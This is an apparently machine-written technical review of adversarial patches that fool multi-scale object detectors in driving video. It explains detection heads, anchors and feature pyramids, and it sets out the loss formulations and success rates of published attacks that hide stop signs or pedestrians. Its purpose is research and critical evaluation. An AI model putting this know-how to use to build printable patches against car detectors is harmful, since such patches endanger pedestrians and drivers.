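# Adversarial patches against multi-scale object detectors in driving video

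## How driving detectors find objects of different sizes

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of a scene, that an attacker or a tester has computed to cause a chosen error in an object detector. An object detector is a neural network that takes a camera image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" or "person". Cars with driver assistance or self-driving functions use detectors to find signs, traffic lights, pedestrians and other vehicles. A patch can be a sticker, a poster or a picture on a screen, and it acts through the camera, so nobody has to touch the car or its software.

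As the car approaches, the patch grows in the image from a few pixels to a hundred or more. Most detectors handle small and large objects in different parts of the network, so the part that handles the patch can change as the car gets closer. The part that handles a given sign can be calculated from the sign's distance, the camera and the detector's settings.

### Patches, goals and access

Research on fooling image recognition began with changes too small for people to notice. The attacker shifts every pixel of an image slightly, under the constraint that no colour value moves by more than a small amount ε, and the network's answer changes. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that constraint: they replaced one part of the image outright with a conspicuous pattern and left the rest alone. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch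 Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, write the result as

x_adv = x ⊙ (1 − M) + ξ ⊙ M

where x is the original image, ξ is the patch, M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the attacker can use any colour a printer can produce. Outside it nothing changes.

Changing every pixel requires access to the image after the camera has taken it. In *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues (2020) set such "on-signal" attacks aside because anyone able to mount one already has complete access to the system. With a patch, an attacker needs only a surface to put it on. In *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) distinguish patches from two other physical methods: textures that cover a whole object, such as a paint scheme for a car, and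 light from a projector or laser.

A patch on a stop sign covers part of the sign, and a detector will miss any sign if enough of it is covered (occlusion), whatever the pattern on the patch. A patch is adversarial only if its pattern has more effect than an ordinary object of the same size in the same place. Brown and colleagues ran a control of this kind for a patch designed to make image classifiers (networks that give one label to a whole picture) output "toaster". They pasted in a photograph of a real toaster at the same range of sizes, and it was far less effective. For a patch meant to hide a sign, the matching control is a blank or randomly coloured sheet. Without that control, a tester cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the sign.

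*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a hiding attack, which makes the detector miss a real object, from an appearing attack, which makes it report an object that is not there. In a mislabelling attack, the detector still draws a box around the object but gives it the wrong class, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign. Modas and colleagues point out that the consequences on the road differ, since a hidden pedestrian may lead to a collision and an invented obstacle to a sudden stop.

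Attackers also differ in what they know about their target. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a production car, but NIST says white-box attacks are still worth studying because they test a system against the worst adversary it could face.

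A black-box attacker can either query the target detector repeatedly or compute the patch on a detector they own and rely on transfer, the effect of a patch on a detector it was not optimised against. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses "black-box" for attacks that read only the detector's scores. Its comparison of earlier work includes an attack that used up to 110,000 queries on a single patch and had no physical test. Cao and colleagues consider transfer more practical, since heavy querying takes a lot of resources and easily raises alarms.

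Adversarial patches for classifiers date from 2017. In October of that year, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) showed that two common detectors still found stop signs that other researchers had altered to fool classifiers. By December, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) had made stickers that fooled a detector, which they described in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers*. Fuller studies followed in 2018.

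### What a detector outputs

YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a family of fast detectors. Its third version, described in *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018), is old but convenient for a worked example. *YOLOv1 to YOLOv10* (2024) still calls it the most popular of the series, much of the patch literature attacks it, and Redmon and Farhadi published all the necessary numbers.

For each candidate box, YOLOv3 produces four numbers for position and size, one objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object), and one score per class, with 80 classes for the COCO collection of everyday photographs. A box's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its highest class score. The detector drops every box whose confidence is below a threshold.

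The confidence threshold is adjustable, and lowering it makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object. A box with an objectness of 0.5 and a stop-sign score of 0.4 has a confidence of 0.2. The detector discards that box at a threshold of 0.25, the default for the older YOLOv2, but keeps it at 0.1. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) used a threshold of 0.1 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, and YOLOv2 still missed their stickered stop sign in 63.5% of the frames of an outdoor video.

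The surviving boxes usually include several for the same object. The detector identifies these duplicates by how much they overlap. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. Non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box, deletes the others whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats with the remaining boxes.

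A hiding attack can therefore lower either factor of the confidence, but it has to do so for every candidate on the object, because a single remaining candidate is enough for a detection. YOLOv2 as Eykholt and colleagues ran it generates 5 boxes in each of 361 cells, or 1,805 in all. Faster R-CNN, a slower design that first proposes regions and then classifies them, generates about 20,000 regions according to *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). Liu, Yang and colleagues use that number to explain why Faster R-CNN still found everything else in a street scene after they pasted Brown's toaster patch into it. Brown and colleagues had predicted this result, reasoning that a patch can determine a classifier's single answer for the whole image, while a detector can report both a toaster and a bicycle.

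IoU has a second job, in scoring attacks, and there it causes trouble. By convention a detection counts as correct only if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Suppose a patch on a pedestrian's coat leaves the detector with a box around just the upper 40% of the body. The IoU is 0.4, the benchmark records a miss, and the attack counts as a success, although a car that receives this box would still brake for what looks like a rather short pedestrian. Cao and colleagues show the same inflation when a patch breaks one box into several fragments, none of which reaches 0.5. They count success only when no predicted box overlaps the person at all. Under that criterion their own method reaches at most 52% on detectors it was not computed for. Older success rates that rest on the 0.5 convention deserve a discount, and its size will vary from study to study. (The convention is not very principled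 to begin with. Redmon and Farhadi cite a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.)

### Strides, anchors and the feature pyramid

A convolutional network shrinks the image as it processes it. Each stage produces a feature map, a grid of cells that each summarise a region of the input. The stride is the number of input pixels from one cell to the next. YOLOv3 makes predictions at strides of 8, 16 and 32, so an input of 416 by 416 pixels gives grids of 52 by 52, 26 by 26 and 13 by 13 cells.

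A detection head is the part of the network that turns one of these maps into boxes. YOLOv3 has three heads, each with its own convolutional layers, and each predicts three boxes per cell. This gives 3 × (52² + 26² + 13²) = 10,647 candidate boxes per image, about three quarters of them from the finest grid.

The boxes do not start from nothing. Each is a correction to an anchor, a rectangle of fixed size. Redmon and Farhadi obtained nine anchors by clustering the box shapes in COCO and dealt them out in order of size:

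- stride 8, small objects: 10×13, 16×30 and 33×23 pixels
- stride 16, medium objects: 30×61, 62×45 and 59×119
- stride 32, large objects: 116×90, 156×198 and 373×326

If an anchor has width p_w and height p_h, the head outputs two numbers t_w and t_h, and the predicted box has width p_w·exp(t_w) and height p_h·exp(t_h). Outputs of zero leave the anchor's size unchanged. Training keeps the head from stretching its smallest anchor over a lorry, although the formula allows it, because only the anchor with the highest IoU is trained to detect each labelled object. Other anchors whose IoU with the object exceeds 0.5 get no objectness signal from it, and the rest are trained to output low objectness. Each head therefore learns to detect objects similar in size and shape to its own anchors.

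A detector that used only fine maps would be poor at finding small objects. Fine maps come from early layers, which register edges and textures but little about what an object is. Deep layers carry that information, but their grids are coarse. An older remedy was to resize the image several times and run the detector on every copy, which took much longer. *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection* (Lin, Dollár and colleagues, 2016) presented a faster one. Its feature pyramid enlarges the coarsest map twofold, adds it to the next finer map, and repeats the process down to the finest map, so that the finer maps also contain information from the deep layers. In the stage that proposes regions, the pyramid raised average recall on small objects by 12.9 percentage points over a single map.

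YOLOv3 borrowed the idea but joins the maps side by side, whereas Lin and colleagues add them. On COCO, its average precision for small objects is 18.3, compared with 5.0 for YOLOv2. Some of that gain must come from the new, larger backbone introduced in the same release, but average precision for large objects rose far less, from 35.5 to 41.9.

In the two-stage detector that Lin and colleagues built on the pyramid, a formula sends each proposed box of width w and height h to a level k:

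k = floor(k₀ + log₂(√(wh) / 224)), with k₀ = 4

The 224 is the side, in pixels, of the images on which such networks are usually pre-trained. Each halving of a box's side moves it one level finer, so a box of 448 by 448 pixels goes to level 5, one of 224 by 224 to level 4, and one of 112 by 112 to level 3. Levels 2 to 5 have strides of 4, 8, 16 and 32. For very small boxes the formula gives a number below the finest level, so implementations assign them to the finest level, a limit given explicitly in *Feedback RoI Features Improve Aerial Object Detection* (2023). *C-DiffDet+* (2025), a car-damage detector, still uses the rule with the same 224 and offset of 4, on five levels with strides from 2 to 32.

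Lin and colleagues use the same head parameters on every level of the pyramid, and found that separate parameters gave similar accuracy. YOLOv3's three heads, by contrast, have different weights, so a patch pattern that suppresses one head is not guaranteed to affect the others.

### Detectors without anchors

Many later detectors, including YOLOv8, have no anchors. Each cell predicts its distance to each of the four sides of the box. In training, some designs assign objects to levels by fixed size limits, while others pick the cells whose predictions already fit the object best. The standard models keep strides of 8, 16 and 32, and small objects still tend to be assigned to the fine maps. But without the list of nine anchor rectangles, nobody can work out from a published table which head will detect a sign of a given size, so one has to run the detector to find out.

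Transformer detectors depart further from the scheme. DETR, the first well-known one, has a fixed set of learned queries, each of which yields at most one box. Each query draws on all positions of the feature map through attention, with weights computed for each image. Training pairs each object with exactly one query, so no separate step is needed to remove duplicate boxes. The original DETR used a single coarse feature map. Later versions combine maps at several strides, but no rule ties a query to a size range.

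*Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (2023) used stickers of varying size and position to compare DETR with YOLO and Faster R-CNN, because a sticker alters only one region while DETR's attention spans the whole image. It is not obvious beforehand whether this attention helps or hurts detection. Context from the rest of the scene may help the network recover a partly covered object, but the sticker can also affect boxes far away from it.

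### One sign at four distances

For a simple camera the height of an object in the image follows from similar triangles:

s = fH / Z

Here H is the object's real height, Z is its distance, and f and s are the focal length and the object's height in the image, both in pixels. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and an image 1,920 pixels wide, which gives a wide-angle view of roughly 88 degrees. A sign 0.75 m high, about the size of a common US stop sign, is then 750/Z pixels high in the image, with Z in metres. Its height in the image doubles each time the car halves its distance to the sign.

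Many detectors shrink the image before processing it. Reducing its width from 1,920 pixels to 416 while keeping its proportions multiplies every length by 0.217. The table gives the sign's height at both resolutions and the YOLOv3 head whose anchor fits it best by IoU. These matches treat the sign's box as a square and use the COCO anchors at both resolutions. The last column gives the result of the pyramid formula for the full image.

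| Distance | Height at 416-pixel width | YOLOv3 head at 416 | Height at full resolution | YOLOv3 head at full resolution | Pyramid level at full resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4 px | small | 19 px | small | 2 (cut off) |
| 20 m | 8 px | small | 38 px | small/medium, near tie | 2 (cut off) |
| 10 m | 16 px | small | 75 px | medium/large, near tie | 2 |
| 5 m | 33 px | small | 150 px | large | 3 |

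At 5 m in the shrunken image, the sign best matches the 33×23 anchor, with an IoU of 0.70. The next best match is the medium head's 30×61 anchor, at 0.51. The sign therefore belongs to the head for small objects, as it has since 40 m. In the full image at 5 m, the sign best matches the 156×198 anchor, with an IoU of 0.73, and belongs to the head for large objects. It passes through the ranges of all three heads on the approach.

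For a YOLOv3 with a 416-pixel input, moving a patch from the far end of the table's range to the near end does not change the head it has to beat from the small-object one to the large-object one. A report that a patch works at 5 m needs to include the input size and the focal length, because doubling the focal length has the same effect on the sign's size in the image as halving the distance.

The pyramid formula assigns the 150-pixel sign to level 3. The car would have to come within about 3.3 m for the sign to reach level 4, and within 1.7 m for level 5. Lin and colleagues resize images so that the shorter side has 800 pixels. If the original is 1,080 pixels high, this shrinks the sign to 111 pixels, which moves it to level 2 because the boundary between levels 2 and 3 is at 112.

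Cao and colleagues note that attackers usually compute patches on images of around 600 pixels, whereas images in driving datasets start at about 1,200 pixels and the people in them take up a smaller part of the picture.

In the top row of the table, the sign is 40 m away and 4 pixels high in the shrunken image. That is half the width of a cell on the finest grid, and the sign's IoU with the smallest anchor is 0.13, so a detector may well miss it even without a patch. In the stop-sign tests of October 2017, both detectors did worse as the sign shrank in the image, and YOLO failed considerably earlier than Faster R-CNN. A miss at long range is evidence that an attack worked only if the same detector finds the clean sign at the same distance.

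At 20 and 10 m on the full image, anchors from two heads fit the sign almost equally well, and a one-pixel change in the sign's height is enough to change which fits best. The best-fit rule is used only in training. When the car is driving, all three heads process every frame, so if a patch suppresses only the head with the closest anchor, the neighbouring head can still detect the sign.

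## What a patch must do to several detection heads at once

All three heads of a YOLOv3 process every frame, and the detector pools their candidate boxes before it applies the confidence threshold. Write c_i for the confidence of candidate i, O for the set of candidates from all heads that lie on one object and have the right class, and τ for the threshold. The detector reports the object if

max c_i ≥ τ, over all i in O

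Zhao and colleagues state the same rule in words, counting an object as detected if any one of the three scales detects it. Non-maximum suppression does not change this, because it deletes a box only when a more confident one overlaps it.

A hiding attack must therefore bring every candidate in O below τ on every head, whereas an appearing attack needs only one candidate above τ, on whichever head is easiest to influence.

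Zhao and colleagues made use of that freedom. They aimed their appearing attack, a poster that YOLOv3 takes for a stop sign, only at the head for small objects, whatever the distance. That head works from the fewest pixels, so they expected it to be the easiest to fool. Their loss, the number that the computation tries to make small, refers to a single cell of the 52 by 52 grid, the one where the poster's centre lies:

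1 − C + β Σ_j (p_j − y_j)²

C is the box confidence at that cell, p_j is its score for class j, y_j is the score the attacker wants for that class, and β is a weight. The other ten thousand or so candidates do not appear in the formula. (Close up, only the middle of the poster influences the cell, so Zhao and colleagues made it a nested patch, with a centre for short distance and a whole for long distance.)

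Appearing attacks do not always succeed more often than hiding attacks. Zhao and colleagues also ran their videos through detectors they had not used to compute the patches. Outdoors, the poster produced a false stop sign in 48.2% of frames on Faster R-CNN and 56.2% on Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN that also outlines each object. The hiding stickers mostly stayed below 20% outdoors, with 9% on Mask R-CNN. Indoors, the stickers worked in about half the frames or more on most detectors, while the poster worked in 2% on Mask R-CNN and 0% on SSD, a one-stage detector like YOLO. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN is very sensitive to stop signs, which makes real signs hard to hide and false detections easy to produce. That fits the outdoor figures but does not explain the poster's 2% indoors.

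### How many heads respond to one sign

Three heads are harder to defeat than one only if more than one head detects the object on its own and a pattern that lowers one head's confidence leaves another's high. The rule alone does not show that both conditions hold, and there are reasons to doubt each.

At 5 m, the sign is 150 pixels high in the full-resolution image and covers about 350 cells of YOLOv3's finest grid, 88 of the middle one and 22 of the coarsest. With three boxes per cell, that makes roughly 1,380 candidates, about 1,050 of them from the head for small objects. But that head's largest anchor measures 33 by 23 pixels and has an IoU of only 0.03 with the sign. Training pushes the head to output low objectness for such poor matches, so the attacker probably doesn't need to suppress it. The heads also share a backbone, and the pyramid passes information from the coarse maps to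 the finer ones, so a pattern that corrupts the deep features can weaken all three heads together.

The objection holds well for a single frame but less well for a drive. In the full-resolution image, the head that best fits the sign changes twice between 40 m and 5 m, so one fixed pattern has to work against all three heads. Near each change, two heads may detect the sign at once. With a 416-pixel input, the small-object head fits best throughout that range, so the other heads probably add little difficulty for the patch.

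A tester can answer this question for a given detector by logging each head's highest confidence as the car approaches, with and without the patch. Zhao and colleagues did not report these figures, and neither did the papers on the 2025 and 2026 attacks discussed below.

### The objective

Most published attacks compute a patch in much the same way. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, write the task as maximising the detector's average error. Turned into a minimisation for hiding, and with two terms that many attacks add, it becomes

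minimise over ξ: E[ L( f( A(ξ, x, t) ) ) ] + λ₁·TV(ξ) + λ₂·P(ξ)

ξ is the patch, x is a scene from a collection of images, and t is a random transformation. A pastes the transformed patch into the scene, f is the detector, and L is a loss that falls as the detector's confidence in the object falls. E is the average over scenes and transformations. TV measures the patch's roughness, P measures how badly a printer would reproduce its colours, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

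The average E is called expectation over transformation, a method Lee and Kolter credit to Athalye and colleagues (2018). A patch optimised on one image at one size may depend on an exact pixel alignment that no camera will reproduce. Averaging over many simulated views favours patterns that work in most of them.

The method covers only the views that the designer simulates. Lee and Kolter varied the patch's width between 80 and 120 pixels, a factor of 1.5, whereas a sign's apparent width grows by a factor of 8 as the camera approaches from 40 m to 5 m. An average success rate can also hide a failure at one size. If a patch works in 80% of the simulated views, the average is the same whether the other 20% are scattered at random or are all close-ups.

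The choice of scenes matters as much as the choice of sizes. Zhao and colleagues noticed that detectors use context, recognising a stop sign more readily outdoors and on a pole. Outdoors, their stickers hid a sign from YOLOv3 in 76.6% of frames without a pole and 53% with one. They therefore placed the simulated sign in realistic positions in street photographs. This raised the average success rate, measured head-on at 5 to 25 m, from 31% to 53% on YOLOv3 and from 43% to 67% on Faster R-CNN. Testing a bare sign in a laboratory will probably overstate the risk on a road.

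Total variation, the smoothness term, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(ξ) = Σ ( |ξ_{i+1,j} − ξ_{i,j}| + |ξ_{i,j+1} − ξ_{i,j}| )

The smoothness penalty is high for a patch of fine speckle and low for one of broad, soft shapes. Cameras blur fine speckle, especially from far away, so a pattern that depends on it tends to fail in the physical world. The penalty can also help in purely digital tests. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, removed it from their attack and measured the change in mean average precision (mAP), a benchmark score that falls when a detector misses objects or draws wrong boxes. Without the penalty, the attack on Faster R-CNN was weaker, with mAP rising from 29.3% to 37.8%, while SSD's mAP hardly changed.

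Lee and Kolter point out that DPatch, the 2018 attack by Liu and colleagues, never limited its pixel values to valid colours, so nobody could print the result. Lee and Kolter's own patch reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 55.4% to 0.25% without that limit and to 13.8% with it. They also moved, rotated and relit the patch in the second test, so the colour limit accounts for only part of the difference. Zhao and colleagues also capped the saturation of every pixel, because they found that printers reproduce muted colours more faithfully.

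### The highest confidence or the sum

The loss L has to turn many confidences into one number. Two simple choices are the highest confidence on the object and the sum over all heads:

L_max = max c_i  L_sum = Σ c_i

The object is hidden in a view if L_max, the quantity in the detection rule, is below τ. L_max is hard to minimise because each optimisation step changes the patch in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and for a maximum that direction depends only on the highest-scoring candidate. Suppose the head for large objects gives the sign a score of 0.70 and the head for medium objects gives it 0.65. The next step lowers the 0.70 without regard to the 0.65, which may rise. The optimisation can alternate between the heads in this way for a long time.

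L_sum takes in every head at every step, but a lower sum does not always mean a better-hidden object. With a threshold of 0.5 and one candidate per head:

| Patch | Large | Medium | Small | Sum | Maximum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.70 | detected |
| B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.40 | hidden |

Patch A has the lower sum but fails. An unweighted sum also gives the finest grid a large influence simply because it supplies three quarters of the candidates, most of which have scores close to zero from the start.

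Many attacks on person detectors use the maximum score. Cao and colleagues trace this choice to AdvPatch, a 2019 attack by Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé. They tested objectness, class score and the product of the two, and got the best results with the highest objectness. That experiment compared kinds of score, so it does not show whether the maximum works better than the sum. Cao and colleagues prefer the maximum partly because averaging needs much more computation.

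A loss that depends on too few cells can fail badly. DPatch moves all the target boxes to the patch, so one grid cell dominates its loss. Lee and Kolter suspect that the detector can satisfy this loss by recognising the patch as an object while still detecting everything else. Their own loss includes every cell that a real object overlaps. With valid colours and random positions, YOLOv3's mAP was 39.6% under DPatch and 13.8% under Lee and Kolter's patch. Their patch did not have to touch the objects it hid, although it affected distant objects less.

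### Disturbing the features before they reach the heads

Since the heads share a backbone, an attacker can also target the features they all use. Zhao and colleagues call their version feature-interference reinforcement. It compares two images that are identical except for the patch on the stop sign in one of them.

Both images go through the detector. From a chosen hidden layer, the method cuts out the part of the feature map that corresponds to the sign, and averages each channel over that part. A layer with 256 channels thus yields a list of 256 numbers, v for the clean sign and v′ for the patched one. After normalising both lists, the method computes

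D = Σ |v − v′|²

and the complete loss is

α·C + β·p + c / D

where C is the box confidence for the sign, p its stop-sign score, and α, β and c are weights. A small loss requires low scores and a large D. Because D is in the denominator, the last term pushes hard while the features of the two signs are still similar and fades once they differ.

YOLOv3's backbone consists of groups of layers, and all layers in a group produce feature maps of the same size. Zhao and colleagues use the last layer of each group, so the loss covers one layer per size. They keep c small because the early layers have large gradients that would otherwise outweigh the other two terms.

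Adding the feature term raised the average success rate on YOLOv3 from 53% to 60% in head-on views at 5 to 25 m, only a third of the gain from realistic street scenes. Zhao and colleagues also plotted how strongly the patch disturbed each layer, and more layers changed when they used the feature term. But the realistic scenes had a similar effect without any term for hidden layers, so the plots do not prove that the feature term is needed to disturb those layers.

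### Transfer and the P3A attack

An attacker without white-box access cannot compute the gradients of these losses on the target detector. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* uses queries to the target instead and reports complete suppression in 77.5% of cases on YOLOv5 and 89.7% on Faster R-CNN. Transfer attacks compute the patch on a surrogate, a detector that the attacker owns.

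Cao and colleagues' transfer attack, P3A, builds on T-SEA, a 2023 attack that needs only one surrogate. T-SEA randomly alters the training images, blanks out parts of the patch, and perturbs the surrogate's internal connections so that the patch is trained against a slightly different detector each time. P3A keeps these steps but changes the loss and how the images are prepared.

Its localisation-confidence loss multiplies three numbers for each candidate: the objectness o, the person score s, and the IoU with the largest person in the image, who is usually the closest. Among the ten candidates with the highest o·s, it takes the largest product:

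L = max ( o · s · IoU )

Cao and colleagues argue that a loss based on scores alone suppresses the well-placed boxes but leaves badly placed ones with moderate confidence, and these become the output. Minimising IoU alone reduced the overlap to about 0.6 but left the confidence high, and the attack failed even on a single image. Minimising the product of score and IoU can also fail, because the optimiser can lower it by shrinking the overlap without removing the box. Cao and colleagues describe such failures, with one box on the head and another on the patch and lower body.

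The change to the images, called probabilistic scale-preserving padding, has a one-half probability of placing a training image of around 600 pixels inside an empty frame of 1,920 by 1,920. The person keeps the same number of pixels but takes up a smaller share of the picture, as in driving footage. The padding can also change which head has to detect the person. Suppose someone is 400 pixels high and 160 wide in a 640-pixel image, and YOLOv3 shrinks its input to 416 pixels. Without padding, the person is 260 pixels high and best fits an anchor of the head for large objects. With padding, the person is 87 pixels high and best fits an anchor of the head for medium objects. The padding makes the patches less effective on ordinary photographs. On the INRIA collection of pedestrian pictures, P3A patches computed on YOLOv4 or YOLOv5 did worse than T-SEA's.

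The success measure is strict about overlapping boxes but lenient about images, because it counts an image as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. Success therefore becomes much more likely as the number of people grows. If a patch hides each person with a probability of 20%, independently of the others, an image with five people counts as a success 67% of the time.

The random-noise control is therefore essential for interpreting the results. The table lists success rates for patches computed on YOLOv2, averaged over eight image collections.

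| Target detector | Random noise | T-SEA | P3A |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 17.0% | 36.2% | 50.2% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 20.8% | 51.0% | 55.5% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 23.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 23.1% | 44.1% | 50.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 31.7% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| SSD | 18.2% | 35.2% | 49.5% |

Noise alone reaches about 20% on YOLOv5, so the optimised pattern adds only about 14 percentage points. On newer detectors, the same P3A patch reached 37.8% (YOLOv8), 45.1% (YOLO11) and 42.2% (RT-DETRv2, a transformer detector), but these tests had no noise control. P3A averages 52% over the 56 pairs of surrogate and target in Cao and colleagues' results, with single pairs ranging from 31% to 86%. Cao and colleagues wrongly give that average as the most that P3A achieves on unseen detectors.

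These figures also suggest that the number of heads is a poor predictor of how well a detector resists a transferred patch. Both attacks succeed more often against the tiny versions of YOLOv3 and YOLOv4, which have two heads, than against the full versions, which have three. But the tiny versions also have much smaller backbones, which could explain the difference. The standard SSD predicts from six feature maps, yet P3A hid people from it about as often as from YOLOv4-tiny.

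### The drive towards a pedestrian

Cao and colleagues also tested P3A from a moving car. They filmed with a phone at 30 frames per second while driving at about 7 km/h, starting 20 m from a person who stood still, facing the camera, with an A4 sheet on the chest. When the sheet was blank, YOLOv4-tiny detected the person with a confidence above 0.9. When it carried the patch, the detector missed the person in every frame from just under 4 m until the car reached them, which was 69 frames or 2.3 seconds. The most consecutive missed frames with other patches were 12 for AdvPatch, 9 for T-SEA and 5 for NAP, an attack designed to look natural.

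The blank sheet rules out simple covering as the cause, and the gap is far longer than those of the older patches. But its duration depends on the car's speed. At 50 km/h, a car covers 4 m in 0.3 seconds, or about 9 frames. The 2.3-second gap was also the longest in the recording, so the detector must have found the person at least some of the time before it, when a car would still have had room to brake. The test used one small detector and a pedestrian who did not move.

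### Several surrogates at once

AdvAD, the attack by Zhu and colleagues from April 2026, computes one patch on two surrogates, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. It minimises a weighted sum of their losses, α₁L₁ + α₂L₂, and adjusts the weights as it goes. Both start at one half. After each step the new weight is

α_m ← α_m − η · ∂L_total/∂α_m

with a small step size η, and the method then rescales the weights. If L_total is the weighted sum, its derivative with respect to α_m is simply L_m, so the detector with the larger loss loses weight. In a hiding attack, a large loss belongs to the detector that still finds the objects. The rule thus shifts effort away from the detector that resists, which is the opposite of optimising for the worst case. Zhu and colleagues say they want to stop models with large losses from dominating.

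In their own tests, the rule made almost no difference. Removing it raised mAP under attack by 0.3 points on YOLOv5, 0.4 on Faster R-CNN and 0.1 on SSD.

On COCO, AdvAD left the three detectors with an average mAP of 28.3%, compared with 32.1% for AdvPatch and 34.2% for T-SEA. Plain grey, white and noise patches left mAP between 50% and 56%, so the attack patterns do more than cover things up. The comparison between attacks is not entirely fair, because Zhu and colleagues computed the AdvPatch and T-SEA patches on YOLOv5 alone, so Faster R-CNN was new to those patches but not to AdvAD's. Only SSD was new to all three, and there AdvAD lowered mAP to 32.1% and AdvPatch to 37.5%. On a second dataset, PASCAL VOC, AdvPatch was slightly stronger than AdvAD against YOLOv5. Zhu and colleagues also tested AdvAD in a driving simulator and on real vehicles, but they give only example pictures of those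 tests, without success rates.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes another attack, which combines several patches on one person. It reduced the mAP of YOLO detectors to between 0.9% and 18.9%, and that of Faster R-CNN to 28.4%. Fragmented and badly placed boxes also lower mAP, so they may account for part of the drop.

### Flat and three-dimensional training images

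*AdvReal* (2025) addresses a different limit of the usual objective, which pastes a flat patch onto a flat photograph. Clothes fold, bodies turn, and light falls unevenly. The method therefore trains on two kinds of image in every batch. In one, the patch lies flat on a photograph of a person. In the other, a three-dimensional model of a person wears it on a shirt and trousers with simulated folds, and the method matches size and lighting to a street scene behind the figure. The loss is

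L = μ₁·L_2D + μ₂·L_3D + μ₃·TV

where each μ is a weight, and L_2D and L_3D are both the confidence of the box that overlaps the person best. This differs from L_max, since the best-placed box need not be the most confident one.

With patches computed on YOLOv2, the new method had an average success rate of 66.8% on seven unseen detectors, compared with 36.7% for T-SEA and between 2% and 4% for plain or noisy clothing. On YOLOv12, a detector from 2025, the new method reached 70.1% and T-SEA 21.7%. The 70.1% comes from digital tests, although the abstract attributes it to physical ones.

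It is hard to say how much of this is due to the joint training. The digital tests used rendered people like those in the training images, and the competing patches had not been trained on such people. *AdvReal* reports that the success rate was still 87.5% without the folds, the scene matching or the perturbation of the surrogate, compared with 93.7% with all three. It gives no result for training on flat images alone.

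The success rates also depend heavily on the overlap criterion. In the figures below, each patch was tested on the detector it was computed on. An attack counts as a success in the first column when the IoU with the person falls below 0.5, and in the second only when it falls below 0.1.

| Detector | IoU below 0.5 | IoU below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 86.8% | 45.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 99.6% | 6.7% |

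In nearly all the apparent successes on Faster R-CNN, a box still overlapped the person. The clothing had fourteen patches, six on the top and eight on the trousers, and the rendered people stood only 1 to 4 m from the camera.

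## Why a patch loses strength with distance

Most patches work less well from further away. The dressed figures in *AdvReal* stood 1 to 4 m from the camera, and the patch that Cao and colleagues filmed from a moving car caused an unbroken run of misses only within the last 4 m. Distance weakens a patch by leaving it fewer pixels and changing how those pixels look. It also makes the detector less certain about the object even with no patch on it, which can help a patch meant to hide the object.

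### Pixels, appearance and certainty

With the camera from the stop-sign example, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a print 30 cm square appears 100 pixels wide at 3 m, 33 at 9 m and 10 at 30 m. Its pixel count therefore drops from 10,000 to about 1,100 and then to 100. If the detector shrinks the image from 1,920 to 416 pixels in width, the print covers roughly two pixels by two at 30 m.

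At greater distances, a printed patch and the person wearing it shrink at the same rate in the image, so the patch still covers the same share of the body. It loses detail, however, because each pixel averages a larger area of the pattern. Fine texture becomes a flat colour, though broad shapes can survive. The detection head that best fits the person can also change as the person appears smaller.

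A photograph of a patch at 30 m looks different from a close-up shrunk to the same size, because air scatters the light, the optics spread it over neighbouring pixels, and the camera's software then sharpens the picture and adjusts its colours. The optical blur has a roughly constant width on the sensor, so it covers a larger share of the patch as distance increases. A blur 2 pixels wide is 2% of the patch's width at 3 m and 20% at 30 m. Many attacks simulate distance only by shrinking the digital patch, which omits these effects.

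A hiding attack only has to push the detector's confidence below a threshold, so its success also depends on how high the confidence was without the patch. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Nearby, the detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.95, the patch lowers it by 0.30, and the detector still reports the person at 0.65. Far away, the detector gives the same person 0.60, the patch lowers it by only 0.15, and the person goes undetected at 0.45. The patch is half as strong at the greater distance, but the attack succeeds. The lower starting confidence doesn't help an appearing attack, which has to raise a confidence above the threshold.

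*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) found both tendencies in tests on cut-out figures of people. As the camera moved back, the detector got worse at finding the cut-outs, even with no patch or a random one. The trained patches also tended to lose their effect, but with large spikes at some distances. The paper attributes these spikes to other factors, such as ambient light and losses in the imaging process.

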